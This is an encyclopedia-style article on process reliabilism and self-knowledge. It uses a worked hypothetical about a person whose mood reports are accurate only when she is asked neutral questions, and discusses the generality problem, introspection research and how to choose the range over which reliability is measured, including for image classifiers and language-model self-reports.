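# Reliabilism about self-knowledge: when a self-report that is reliable only in some contexts counts as knowledge

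## Self-reports, self-knowledge and reliabilism

A self-report is a statement that people or language models make about their own present state, reasons or dispositions. Examples are "I have a headache", "I took the flat because of the commute" and "I lose my temper easily". Such reports often seem to express self-knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) defines as knowledge of one's own mental states, such as what one is feeling, thinking or wanting. Reliabilism is a family of theories whose central claim is that what makes a belief justified, or makes it knowledge, is that it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs.

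Self-reports are an awkward test for that claim because their accuracy can vary so much with the circumstances. A theory that grades beliefs by the accuracy of their source has to account for sources whose reliability is context-relative, meaning that they are accurate in some conditions and inaccurate in others.

In a hypothetical case, a colleague asks Ines whether she is irritated. When people ask her this neutrally, her answer is right 90 times in 100. When they ask in a leading way ("You're not irritated, are you?"), she tends to go along with the suggestion. People mostly ask this way when she is irritated and they hope she isn't, so her answer is right only 30 times in 100. Today the colleague asks neutrally, and Ines correctly answers that she is irritated. The problem is whether she knows that she is.

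It is hard to settle this by Ines's overall accuracy, because that depends on what the people around her ask, even if nothing about her changes. If nine in ten of the questions she is asked are neutral, she is right 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84 times in 100. If half are neutral, she is right 60 times in 100. Where *p* is the share of neutral questions, her score is 30 + 60*p* per cent, so she is wrong more often than right when fewer than a third of the questions are neutral.

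In the example, she may simply notice her irritation, or she may infer it from the tone of the emails she has been sending. Philosophers use the word "introspection" only for the first kind of process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), a process is introspective only if it yields judgments about the mind, about one's own mind only, and about what is going on in it now or was a moment ago. Someone who learns that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror gains self-knowledge without introspecting. Self-knowledge is therefore broader than introspection, and reliabilism can in principle apply to every way of gaining it.

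### Process reliabilism

The most relevant version of the theory here is process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that yields mostly true beliefs. It goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. In *Knowledge*, a short note written in 1929 and published posthumously in 1931, he counted a belief as knowledge if it was true, certain and obtained by a reliable process. Ramsey hardly argues for this in the note, but Tang (2025), in *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, finds more of the reasoning in a 1926 paper, where Ramsey held that the mind works by general habits. On his view, an individual opinion can be praised directly only for being true, but it can be praised indirectly if the habit that produced it is good. Ramsey applied this to memory, holding that how far to trust a particular feeling of remembering depends on how often the remembered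 event really took place when that feeling occurs. We could assess a feeling of irritation in the same way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) reports that in 1973 David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. He was explaining non-inferential knowledge, which is knowledge not reached by reasoning, and he focused on beliefs as indicators more than on the psychological processes that lead to them.

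Goldman (1979) arrived at the process version six years later, in *What Is Justified Belief?*, while considering self-knowledge. He examined the old idea that beliefs about one's present mental states are justified because of a special tie between the state and the belief. Perhaps the truth of such a proposition guarantees that one believes it. Goldman replied that one might also believe it when it is false. Even if anyone who is awake must believe that he is awake, people may still believe it while they dream. Perhaps, instead, believing the proposition guarantees that it is true. Against this, Goldman imagined a law of nature under which anyone who believes he is in brain state B is in B. A surgeon artificially induces B in a patient, who suddenly believes, for no apparent reason, that he is in B. His belief could not have been false, yet Goldman thought it plainly unjustified.

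His diagnosis was that both proposals ignore what causes the belief. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation yield unjustified beliefs, and they produce a great deal of error. Perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection yield justified ones, and what they produce is generally true. Hence the proposal that justification depends on the reliability of the causing process. (The surgeon's patient is a slightly uncomfortable example for Goldman too. A belief that cannot be false would seem to come from a process with a perfect score, unless the process in question is something broader, such as tampering with the brain, which would generate plenty of falsehoods elsewhere. How one describes the process already matters.)

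For Goldman, a process is a general operation that turns inputs into beliefs, because only a general type can have a property like "producing truth 80% of the time". What Ines does today happens only once, so it has a truth rate only as an instance of some process type. Saying which type counts is the generality problem. Goldman raised it himself and left it unsolved. He also declined to say how high the rate must be, though it need not reach 100%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it must surely exceed 50%, presumably by quite a lot. On that standard, 90% looks high enough, 84% is probably fine, 60% is unclear, and 30% looks too low.

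Justification also comes in degrees on this view. In Goldman's example, Jones believes that he has just seen a mountain goat. His belief is better justified if he had a good look from thirty yards than if he caught a glimpse from far off, because beliefs based on distant glimpses are more often wrong. The neutral question seems comparable to the good look. If Ines infers her mood from her emails, even sound reasoning can lead her to a false belief when its premises are false. The theory therefore also requires that her beliefs about the emails be justified and that her reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly yields truths when its premises are true.

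### Justification, knowledge and what Ines need not know

Reliabilists have offered separate theories of justification and knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives the simplest version of each. A belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. A person knows something if and only if she believes it, it is true, and a reliable process formed the belief. Suppose for the moment that the relevant process is answering neutral questions. Then on the ten occasions in a hundred when Ines gets a neutral question wrong, her belief is justified but isn't knowledge, because it is false. On the thirty occasions when she gets a leading question right, her belief is true, but no reliable process formed it.

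Most philosophers think that justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, because of counterexamples Edmund Gettier published in 1963. In one, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's belief is true and justified but isn't knowledge. Goldman agreed, and held in his 1979 paper that knowledge requires justification but that a justified true belief may still fail some further requirement. Someone who denies that Ines knows can therefore argue that her process is unreliable, or grant that it is reliable and argue that something else is missing.

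Several writers address only the first issue. Michaelian (2009), in *Reliabilism and Privileged Access*, treats process reliabilism only as a theory of justification, and argues that it probably supports the modest claim that when the introspective mechanism is working properly, a person's belief about the content of a present thought is justified, though it may be false. Michaelian recognises that even this claim depends on how one delimits the process of introspection, since psychologists have found many errors in people's accounts of themselves.

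Process reliabilism, at least in its basic version, does not require Ines to know that her process is reliable. Goldman's reason is that many good beliefs would fail this requirement. People remember facts long after they have forgotten the evidence, and if the evidence was sound and the memory is accurate, the belief still seems justified, even though the person can no longer defend it. The stock example is the chicken-sexer, who can tell male chicks from female ones with great success but has no idea how she does it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers find it quite plausible that she knows the sex of the chick. Externalism is the general position that a person may lack access to some of what connects her belief to the truth.

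Externalism is particularly appealing for self-knowledge. Hardly anyone could explain how they tell irritation from tiredness, and a small child who says that she is sad has never considered whether such judgments are accurate. Armstrong took introspection to be a kind of self-scanning mechanism that carries information from a mental state to a belief about it, and on accounts like his the person need know nothing about the causal connections involved. Externalism also avoids the threat of a regress. If Ines had to know that her process was reliable, that knowledge would come from a second process, which she would also have to know was reliable, and so on. The drawback is that Ines may know that she is irritated without being in a position to say that she knows. Goldman accepted this, since he thought one can know something without knowing that one knows it.

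### The belief, the report and the hearer

"Ines is right" can mean that her belief about her mood is true, that her statement about it is true, or that the belief a colleague forms on hearing the statement is true. These can be true at different rates. If Ines is polite, for example, she may correctly believe that she is irritated but say that she is fine. The numbers 90 and 30 apply to both her beliefs and her reports only if she says what she thinks.

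We can rate a report the way we rate a thermometer, which has no beliefs, by counting how often it is right and noting the conditions in which it goes wrong. We have to rate the hearer's belief separately because he may know things that affect how much to trust the report. If nine in ten questions are neutral, a colleague who takes every answer at face value is right as often as Ines is, 84 times in 100. Another colleague notices when a question is leading and, since it has only two possible answers, believes the opposite of what she says. He is right 70 times in 100 after leading questions and 88 times in 100 overall, so his beliefs are more reliable than the reports they rest on.

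A degree of confidence can match how often something is true over the long run and still be wrong for a particular case. Tang describes a forecaster who knows that it rains in Bali on 70 per cent of days, and so announces a 70 per cent chance of rain every day, whatever the season or the state of the sky. Her figure matches the frequency of rain over the long run, but she is not much good at her job. A colleague who is 84 per cent sure of everything Ines says about her mood makes the same mistake, because he trusts her answers to neutral questions too little and her other answers far too much. Tang requires that a degree of confidence match the chance of truth given the grounds it rests on, and that the person have no fuller grounds that would give a different figure. A colleague who heard how the question was worded has fuller grounds, so he should not simply settle on 84 per cent.

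These distinctions matter for language models. Rating a model's beliefs would require deciding whether it has any, which is contested, but an investigator can rate its reports without deciding this. If there is some way to check the model's state, the investigator can count how often its statements about that state are correct, and how often users who rely on them end up with true beliefs. High scores on both counts would let a user know something about the model from its reports. They would not show that the model knows it, because every definition of knowledge given above requires a belief.

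### States, reasons and traits

"I am irritated", "I am irritated because the meeting ran over" and "I am an irritable person" are about different things, so there is little reason to expect them to be equally accurate. The first reports a current state, which is the usual target of introspection. Philosophers disagree about whether people detect such states, interpret them, or sometimes bring them about by reporting them.

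The second makes a claim about a cause. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people commonly explain their own choices by applying everyday theories about what moves people, much as an outside observer would. Shoppers who had picked a pair of stockings, for instance, denied that its position in the display had influenced them, though it apparently had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection, Nisbett and Wilson also thought that people could know their attitudes and current sensations with "near certainty". So Ines could reliably report whether she is irritated but not why. Reasons differ slightly from causes, however. When she gives her reason for leaving the meeting early, she may be stating what counts, for her, in favour of leaving, and this can be accurate even if something else did more to make her leave.

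A report of a lasting trait goes further beyond the present moment. Contemporary philosophers of mind generally deny that anyone can introspect a character trait directly. To say truly that she is irritable, Ines needs to remember how she has behaved and know something about how other people behave, and her friends may be better at both. A single accuracy figure for all self-reports would obscure these differences between kinds of report, as would a single figure for all of Ines's reports.

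### Where the views divide

Two philosophers who accept process reliabilism and agree on the figures for Ines can still disagree about whether she knows. First, they may disagree about which process to assess. If it is answering questions about her mood, her score is 84, 60 or something else, depending on who she is with. If it is answering neutral questions about her mood, her score is 90. Even if they agree on the process, they still have to decide which occasions to count: every question anyone might ask her, the questions she usually gets, or only questions like today's.

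Philosophers also disagree about whether Ines must recognise which context she is in to have knowledge. She may be unable to tell a neutral question from a leading one, and so would have answered a leading question today just as confidently. A thoroughgoing externalist will say that this does not matter as long as today's question was neutral. Others find it hard to credit her with knowledge if she cannot tell when her self-reports are reliable.

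The example also assumes the figures 90 and 30. In practice, someone would have to work them out by checking on many occasions whether Ines really was irritated, using some means other than asking her.

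## The view that the whole mechanism must be reliable

On one view, Ines knows that she is irritated only if the whole mechanism she uses to judge her own moods is reliable. If that mechanism often goes wrong, she doesn't know, however accurate her answers are when people ask neutrally. Anyone who holds this view must say what counts as the whole mechanism, which is a version of the generality problem.

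### The generality problem

Richard Feldman named the generality problem in 1985. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree close to the house, and believes that there is a maple there. The process in her eyes and brain that produced this belief belongs to many types, each with its own truth rate. It is a case of forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and of recognising a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable. Because she is looking through a pane of glass, it is also a case of identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable.

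Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, quotes Feldman on two ways to choose the wrong type of process. A very narrow type may contain only one case. It is then 100% reliable if the belief is true and 0% reliable if it is false, so every true belief counts as justified. If the type is very broad, such as "inferring", every inferred conclusion counts as equally justified, however bad the reasoning. Alston thought the first difficulty was easy to remove. A new thermometer can be reliable before anyone has used it, because reliability depends on how often it would be right over a suitable range of uses. A type of process with only one actual case can have a truth rate in the same sense.

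That still leaves a choice between types, and in Ines's case that choice determines whether her belief counts as knowledge. Her score is 90 if the type is answering neutral questions about her mood, but it varies with the people around her if the type is answering any question about her mood. Today's belief also belongs to the broader type of judgments about her own mind, which includes all her theories about why she does things and may have a much lower score. A reliabilist who already feels sure whether Ines knows can pick a type that gives that verdict.

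Conee and Feldman set three requirements on a solution to prevent this. First, the rule for choosing types must be principled. They compare an unprincipled rule to a theory that horses win races because they are "the suitable type of horse", where the theorist decides which type is suitable by looking at which horses won. Second, the rule must give defensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified. Third, it must keep to the spirit of reliabilism. Someone could recognise just two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", and get plausible results, but then the quality of the evidence would determine whether a belief is justified, and the reliability of the process would play no part. So a reliabilist can't choose the type "answering neutral questions" just because Ines answers those well. They need a reason for separating neutral questions from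 leading ones that doesn't depend on how accurately she answers them.

### Typing a belief by the function behind it

Alston looked for that reason in psychology. He considered only the last step in forming a belief, from the experience or other beliefs that prompt it to the belief itself. He held that in this step the mind carries out a function in the mathematical sense, a rule that maps inputs to outputs as addition maps two numbers to their sum. Someone who recognises a maple may be going by the shape of the leaves, the bark, or the outline of the whole tree. Many rules would lead from what she sees to the belief that it is a maple, but Alston assumed that she is following only one of them and that the reliability of this rule is what matters. Facts such as the day of the week are not part of the rule.

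A good argument for this view is that reliabilists think a belief is justified because of how it came about, so the type of process they assess should reflect what actually brought it about. The proposal is also principled, since one can investigate which rule a person is following without first deciding whether her belief is justified. To find out which rule Sam followed in inferring that John will come to the party, one can give Sam other arguments, some of the same logical form and some not, and see what he concludes. Alston admitted that reliabilists would have to give up their view if there were no fact about which rule a person followed.

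Conee and Feldman reply that a person follows several rules at once. Smith is disposed to believe there is a maple nearby when she sees this exact leaf shape. That disposition is part of a broader one to form the same belief from a range of similar shapes, which is part of a general disposition to classify trees by leaf shape. The general disposition would have led her to believe there was an oak or an elm if the leaves had been different. Her forming the belief about the maple manifests all three dispositions. Similarly, when a pot of water boils at sea level, the event is a case of water boiling at that pressure, of water boiling, and of a liquid boiling, and none of these descriptions is more physically real than the others.

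Alston could answer by always choosing the narrowest rule, and in places he assumes that any difference in input that registers with the person means a different function. Conee and Feldman think that types this narrow produce absurd verdicts. In one of their cases, Jones believes that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches along the edge of a leaf, divides by six, his "tree number", gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm. As it happens, only elm leaves have exactly that look, so the narrow process from that look to the belief "elm" is never wrong, and Jones ranks as highly as a botanist under the theory.

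Narrow functions also don't help someone who thinks the whole mechanism must be reliable. Alston held that a person who sees a mountain goat close up uses a different function from someone who sees one far away, because different features of the experience are involved. By the same reasoning, if Ines registers the suggestion in a leading question at all, she uses a different function to answer leading questions, and only her score of 90 bears on today's belief. Alston gives reliabilists a reason to look for the right type in Ines's psychology, but he doesn't show that they will find a single large mechanism there.

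### Algorithms, parameters and leading questions

Lyons made a more exact proposal in *Algorithm and Parameters* (2019). By "algorithm" he means a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to outputs. One can multiply two numbers by looking up the answer in a large table, by repeated addition, or by the method of partial products taught in school. These are three algorithms for the same function. Lyons points out that psychologists already distinguish processes in this way, for example when they separate reading a word aloud by looking up the whole word in memory from reading it by converting letters into sounds.

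Lyons ties algorithms to the mechanisms that carry them out, so that no one can divide the algorithms arbitrarily. Recognising dogs and recognising cats count as one process if no injury could remove the first ability and spare the second. More precisely, a function is unitary relative to a mechanism if the mechanism can compute it and no part of the mechanism could compute part of it without help from elsewhere. In that case, Lyons calls the difference between seeing a dog and seeing a cat one of "mere content", which does not change the type of process.

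Lyons finds algorithms alone too coarse for his purposes, because a person may use the same one in daylight and in the dark, or drunk and sober, with very different results. He therefore adds parameters, such as attention, mood and arousal. A parameter is a general psychological variable that affects processing systematically, across a wide range of inputs and in accordance with psychological laws. The type whose reliability matters consists of the complete algorithm and the values of all the parameters affecting it. The day of the week is again excluded, because there are presumably no psychological laws about it.

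Whether a leading question changes a parameter depends on what the wording does to Ines. It might make her pay less attention to how she feels, or raise the strength of feeling she needs before she says yes. If suggestion has effects like these generally, on questions about memory and taste as well as mood, it is a parameter. Neutral questions set it to a different value, and the type that produced today's belief scores 90. The result is the same if a leading question makes her stop consulting her feelings and adopt what the questioner seems to believe, since that would be another algorithm.

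If Ines instead always combines two clues, how she feels and what the other person seems to think, and always gives them the same weight, then the wording of the question is one more input, like the shape of a dog or a cat. A neutral question just doesn't provide the second clue. Her answers to both kinds of question therefore belong to a single type with a single reliability score. The distinction between an input and a parameter is rather fine here, and Lyons leaves it to psychologists to draw.

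Some of the difference in accuracy comes from how often Ines is irritated when people ask, not from how she processes the question. Suppose, to simplify, that she accepts every suggestion that she isn't irritated. She is then right after 30 leading questions in 100 because she is calm on 30 of those occasions. If she were calm on 90 of them, she would be right 90 times with the same suggestibility. Lyons treats the choice of environment as a separate problem. He also refuses to classify processes by factors that are merely correlated with error, unlike the philosopher James Beebe, whose earlier proposal used any factor that changes the chance of a true belief.

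In the original example, Ines tends to go along with the suggestion, which seems more like a change in processing than awkward timing. So Lyons's way of typing processes probably supports the verdict that she knows, at least for leading questions. The view that the whole mechanism must be reliable is more promising when the same mechanism produces reports on different subjects.

### How errors about causes could count against reports of thoughts

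People are often wrong about why they did something, and Michaelian sets out an argument that these errors would undermine their beliefs about what they are thinking. The argument grew out of work by Hilary Kornblith, who argued in 1998 for a limited scepticism about self-knowledge. Some psychological conditions cause people to misjudge their own mental lives and can't be detected by introspection by those who have them. Kornblith concluded that people generally lack the evidence to justify their claims about themselves, and that there is considerably less self-knowledge than most of us suppose. He allowed that many cases of self-knowledge escape this argument. He also drew on the experiments in which people misreport the causes of their choices.

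Michaelian suspects that Kornblith's own argument doesn't threaten beliefs about present thoughts. But he builds a different one out of the experiments, which is a problem for reliabilists in particular. It concerns what philosophers call occurrent propositional attitudes, such as the belief or desire that is going through someone's mind now. Michaelian grants from the start that people are highly accurate about the content of these. In slightly simplified form, the argument runs:

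1. If process reliabilism is true, people's introspective beliefs about their present thoughts are justified only if introspection is a reliable process, even granted that these particular beliefs are mostly true.
2. Introspection is a reliable process only if the psychological mechanism behind it is reliable.
3. There is reason to think that this mechanism is unreliable.
4. So there is reason to think that introspection is an unreliable process.
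5. So there is reason to think that, if process reliabilism is true, even a properly working introspective mechanism does not guarantee justified beliefs about present thoughts.

The second step comes from Alston's way of sorting processes into types by function, although Michaelian takes the relevant function to be much broader than those in most of Alston's examples. The third comes from the experiments, plus the assumption that the mechanism behind people's explanations of their choices also produces their beliefs about what they are thinking now. Nisbett and Wilson held that people explain their choices with everyday theories. If the assumption is right, the mechanism's errors about causes lower the reliability of the process behind both kinds of belief.

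How far errors about causes lower a mechanism's overall reliability depends on how many of its beliefs are about causes. Suppose that a single mechanism is right 95 times in 100 about present thoughts and 30 times in 100 about causes. If a fifth of its beliefs are about causes, it is right 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 30 = 82 times in 100, which still seems fairly reliable. It would be wrong more often than right only if more than about 69% of its beliefs were about causes. Michaelian infers from the wide range of known errors that such a mechanism would be highly unreliable overall. But psychologists designed these experiments to bring errors out, and we can't tell from the range of errors how often people make them. The third step is therefore weaker than it looks, even if there is only one mechanism.

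One might also object to the use of Alston, given the trouble with his proposal. Michaelian's fallback is that every event falls under endless types, yet scientists and ordinary people still pick out the ones that matter. Epistemologists may do the same, which he thinks in practice means looking at how the mind is organised. *A defense of parrying responses to the generality problem (2017)* contrasts replies that parry the problem with attempts to construct a theory of which types are relevant. Relying on ordinary practice is a problem here because people who hear about Ines may well disagree about which type matters, leaving no settled practice to follow.

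### Whether present thoughts have a mechanism of their own

Michaelian himself replies that the third step fails if a separate mechanism produces beliefs about present thoughts, because errors about causes would then come from a different process. He goes through the main theories of mindreading, the ability to tell what someone is thinking, and asks what each implies about reading one's own mind.

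According to the theory theory, we work out what other people think by applying a body of assumptions about how minds work, usually without noticing, and we work out our own thoughts the same way. In one version, people rely only on perception of themselves and background beliefs, including what they already believe about their own minds. They judge their own thoughts better than other people's only because they have observed themselves for longer. Michaelian concedes that if this single-source version is correct, reliabilism probably can't give people even modest special access to their own thoughts. He thinks it has little chance of being correct, because people are more accurate about their present thoughts than it allows.

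In the other version, a special mechanism also gives people a kind of information about their own present thoughts that they lack about other people's. This mechanism doesn't help them when they are asked what caused something they did, so they construct an explanation afterwards, which can be wildly wrong. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich complained that it isn't clear what the theory is still needed for if there is such a mechanism. Michaelian sets this aside, since for his purposes it is enough that the mechanism is separate.

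Simulation theorists think that people understand others by using their own minds as a model. They imagine the other person's situation and see what they themselves would decide or feel. People can't plausibly learn what they are currently thinking by simulating themselves, so the theory needs another explanation of how they do. Goldman, who was both a simulation theorist and a reliabilist, suggested that people can detect qualities of their own mental states, including qualities of the contents of thoughts. Nichols and Stich found this hard to believe because it is unclear what kind of mechanism could detect them. If such a mechanism exists, it is distinct from whatever people use to reconstruct their past reasons.

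Nichols and Stich propose a hybrid account. They keep the theory theorists' explanation of how people predict others and explain their own past behaviour, and add a mechanism for monitoring one's own present mental states. If a person believes that it is raining, the mechanism takes that belief and produces the belief "I believe that it is raining". The same mechanism, or others like it, would do this for desires and intentions. Such a simple operation is unlikely to go wrong, and it needs no theory of why people act as they do.

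Every account on Michaelian's list except the single-source theory theory includes a separate mechanism for present thoughts, so the reply works if any of them is true. The reply also assumes that people are accurate about their present thoughts, which Michaelian regards as uncontroversial and does not argue for. He uses this premise both to argue against the single-source theory theory and to support his claim that the separate mechanism is reliable, since a separate mechanism could still be unreliable. The reply concerns thoughts, whereas Ines's belief is about an emotion. A mechanism that turns "it is raining" into "I believe that it is raining" wouldn't give her the belief that she is irritated, so she would need a similar mechanism for emotions.

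The single-source theory has better support than Michaelian's brief dismissal suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Alison Gopnik found that children become able to attribute beliefs, desires and pretence to themselves and to others at the same age. Children whom an experimenter has tricked are no quicker to recognise that they held a false belief a moment ago than that another person holds one. Gopnik thinks that adults seem to see their own thoughts directly only because they are experts, much as a strong chess player seems to see that a move is good. She allows that people have some direct evidence about themselves, since they can draw conclusions about their own minds while sitting still and silent. The encyclopedia concludes that complete parity between knowing oneself and knowing others is probably impossible to defend.

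### If self-knowledge is interpretive, or comes from many processes

A partial parity is easier to defend, and Peter Carruthers argued for one in 2011, two years after Michaelian's paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers holds that people can introspect inner speech, visual images and similar states, but know their own beliefs and desires only by interpretation, as they know other people's. This is awkward for Michaelian because his reply was meant to protect beliefs and desires, and because he had tentatively credited Carruthers, based on a 1996 paper, with the version of the theory theory that includes a special source.

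If Carruthers is right, one interpretive mechanism may well produce both "I want to leave" and "I want to leave because the meeting ran over". The first belief could still be justified, because someone who interprets herself can draw on inner speech and imagery that nobody else can observe. These may be a good guide to what she wants but a poor guide to why she wants it. A supporter of the whole-mechanism view would still pool the two kinds of belief, but the arithmetic above suggests that the pooled score might be high enough anyway. Feelings may also be among the states that Carruthers thinks we can introspect. If so, Ines could notice directly that something feels unpleasant, but she would still have to interpret the feeling as irritation.

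Other philosophers doubt that introspection is a single process. According to the encyclopedia, introspecting sensations, emotions and attitudes need not involve the same process. Ramm (2016), in *Dimensions of Reliability in Phenomenal Judgment*, distinguishes the claim that people make many errors in judging their current experience from the claim that faulty machinery peculiar to introspection causes those errors. Ramm argues against the second claim, because the main errors can be traced to attention, working memory and the concepts people apply, all of which perception also uses. Attending to a pain or a mental image makes people worse at judging what is in front of them, and vice versa, which suggests that introspection and perception share one supply of attention.

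One of Ramm's cases, taken from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, closely resembles that of Ines. A man is banging the dishes about, and when his partner remarks that he seems grumpy, he thinks it over and sincerely denies it. Ramm suggests that the man's anger makes him turn his attention away from the feeling almost as soon as he reaches it. But the grumpiness may never have become conscious, in which case he made no error about his experience. Attention is a parameter in Lyons's typing, so if poor attention caused the man's mistake, the mistake belongs to a different type from a calm and attentive answer and would not count against such an answer.

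Shared machinery is also a problem for the demand that the whole mechanism be reliable. If Ines uses the same attention, memory and concepts to judge her moods as to judge that there is a cup on the table, then the whole mechanism also produces all her perceptual beliefs, most of which are true. Her beliefs about her moods would then count as justified because she perceives things like cups reliably. This is Feldman's problem with very broad types again. Conee and Feldman also warn that "mechanism" can be as vague as "process". When someone makes a visual judgment that depends only on telling black from white, the mechanism might be her entire visual system, the part sensitive to black and white, or just the portion of that part active at the time.

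Lyons's point about injuries makes the issue partly empirical. If brain damage could leave Ines able to tell that she is irritated but unable to judge why, then different mechanisms produce the two judgments, and her mistakes about why she left the meeting early don't count against her belief about her mood. If no damage could separate the two abilities, the mistakes do count, in proportion to how often she makes them. We can't tell which is true by reflecting on the example. Michaelian accepts that, for a reliabilist, how much special access people have to their own minds is an empirical question, which his brief survey can't answer definitively.

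## The view that reliability in the relevant contexts is enough

Even if a single mechanism produces all of Ines's beliefs about her own mind, a reliabilist can deny that all its mistakes count against what she believes today. A household thermometer may be accurate between −10 and 40 degrees and useless in an oven. It works by the same physical process in both places, but its failure in the oven is no reason to distrust it in the bedroom. We judge it by its performance in only some cases. The range of evaluation is the set of cases over which we compute a process's share of true results.

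On the view that reliability in the relevant contexts is enough, a process can justify beliefs in contexts where it is accurate even if it fails elsewhere. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, notes that reliabilists rarely discuss which uses of a process count towards its reliability, and that they usually seem to assume every use in the actual world does. If only neutral questions count for Ines, her score is 90, no matter how often people ask her leading ones.

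Anyone who holds this view has to say what makes a context relevant, and can't just answer that the relevant contexts are the ones in which Ines is accurate. Philosophers have appealed instead to how similar the cases are, to the conditions in which the process developed, and to the purposes of the person assessing the belief. Most of them discuss justification rather than knowledge, but Ines's belief that she is irritated is true, so on the simplest reliabilist theory it is knowledge if it is justified.

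### Counting only similar cases

Buijsman's argument for a smaller range starts from image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture. A user who can't see the picture simply believes the program's output, for example that the picture contains a dog. Developers test these programs on pictures they held back from the training data, and a good program labels more than 90% of them correctly.

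Almost every such program is unreliable over the full range of inputs it could receive. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and few programs have a label for nonsense. Slight changes to a photograph of a yellow bus have led a classifier to output "ostrich". Realistic scenes can also cause errors. Buijsman cites a 2019 experiment in which a classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but mislabelled 97% of their possible poses, for example labelling an overturned school bus a snowplough. Newer programs may do better with overturned buses, but the argument requires only a process that is accurate over a substantial range and inaccurate beyond it.

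Buijsman thinks users can clearly get justified beliefs from such programs, which do fairly well in self-driving cars on motorways and often outperform people within a narrow domain. If so, a reliabilist can't count every possible input when measuring a program's reliability. One could object that the user's belief may instead be justified by having heard that the program passed its tests, which Buijsman grants the user probably has. But a basic reliabilist can't insist that the user needs this information, because they have already accepted that the chicken-sexer doesn't.

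One could instead keep the full range and narrow the process type to "believing the program about ordinary pictures". Buijsman replies that the leading ways of typing processes don't produce this type. The user reads the label and believes it, whether the picture shows a parked bus or an overturned one. The mental steps and the parameters are the same in both cases, so Lyons's proposal counts them as a single type. Juan Comesaña's proposal does too, because it classifies processes by the evidence on which a person bases a belief, and in both cases the evidence is that the program gave that output. James Beebe's proposal would separate the two kinds of picture, but it would also separate all the true beliefs from all the false ones.

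The argument is weaker for Ines than for the user of a classifier, because she hears how the question is worded. The range matters only if the wording is an input to a single procedure. Otherwise, answering a neutral question and answering a leading one are already different types of procedure.

Buijsman restricts the range of cases in two ways, one of which concerns content. To judge whether a belief that there is a hammer in the picture is justified, we should look at cases where the program outputs "hammer" and cases where it ought to. Classifiers are good at recognising teapots, cats and hammers but bad at recognising screens and printers, and mistakes about printers seem irrelevant to a belief about a hammer. Including the cases where the program ought to output "hammer" means we count the hammers it misses as well as its false alarms.

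This restriction can change Ines's score a lot. Suppose that on 100 occasions when people ask her neutrally, she is irritated on 20. She recognises it on 14 of those and misses it on 6, and on 4 of the other 80 she wrongly thinks she is irritated. She is right 90 times in 100. But only the 24 occasions when she is irritated or thinks she is bear on the belief "I am irritated", and she is right on 14 of them, or 58%. If instead she were irritated on 50 occasions, missed 5 and had 5 false alarms, she would still be right 90 times in 100, but her score for this belief would be 45 out of 55, or 82%. So even if only neutral questions count, being right 90 times in 100 doesn't show that her belief that she is irritated comes from a reliable process.

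The other restriction concerns the input, which must be close to the actual one. Computer scientists have ways of measuring this. One that Buijsman mentions adds up the differences between two inputs on every variable, after dividing each difference by how much that variable typically varies:

distance(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / *m*ₖ

Here *x*ₖ is the value of variable *k*, such as the brightness of a pixel or an applicant's income, and *m*ₖ is the typical deviation of that variable from its median. Dividing by *m*ₖ keeps a variable with a wide spread, like income, from outweighing one with a narrow spread, like age. Buijsman also leaves out implausible changes, such as giving a face a third eye.

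He illustrates the result with programs that classify faces by gender. A 2018 study found that such programs were right about 99% of the time for white men but only 65.3% of the time in the worst case. On his account, a user who believes the output for a white man's face has a justified belief, because the program does well on similar faces. A user who believes the output for a Black woman's face probably doesn't, even though both users do the same thing and may not know that the program's accuracy varies.

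It is less clear how to measure distance in Ines's case. "Are you irritated?" and "You're not irritated, are you?" differ by only a few words, so if we measure by wording, leading questions are close to today's question and her bad answers to them count. The two questions are much further apart in the social pressure they put on her. If pressure is the right measure and her record on this particular belief is good enough, Buijsman's account supports the verdict that she knows. But the account doesn't settle which measure to use for conversations.

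### Normal conditions and all conditions

David Henderson and Terence Horgan took nearly the opposite view in 2006. In one of their examples, which Buijsman discusses, Athena and Fortuna are in a region full of barn façades, which look like barns from the front but have nothing behind them. All the yellow buildings there happen to be real barns. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, and because it was yellow, she now takes every yellow building for a barn. She is right every time in this region. Athena has long experience of barns and recognises them in the usual way, so she mistakes many of the façades here for barns.

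Henderson and Horgan think that Athena's beliefs are justified and Fortuna's aren't, which is the reverse of what their local records suggest. They conclude that a process must be reliable across a wide range of possible environments, which they call transglobal reliability. They reason that we want processes that people have refined in response to success and failure, and that such processes will tend to work in many environments.

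Whether Ines meets this standard depends on how we classify her process, so widening the range of environments doesn't remove the need to choose a type. If her process is answering questions about her mood, it is unreliable in the many possible environments where most questions are leading. If it is answering neutral questions, she may well meet the standard, since a neutral question is much the same in any office.

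Peter Graham objected in 2014 that the standard is too demanding. Some birds identify mates by beak colour alone. This works where they live but would fail in many other possible environments, as would much of perception. Graham argues that Fortuna is accurate by sheer luck, and that we can require accuracy to be more than luck without requiring it in every environment.

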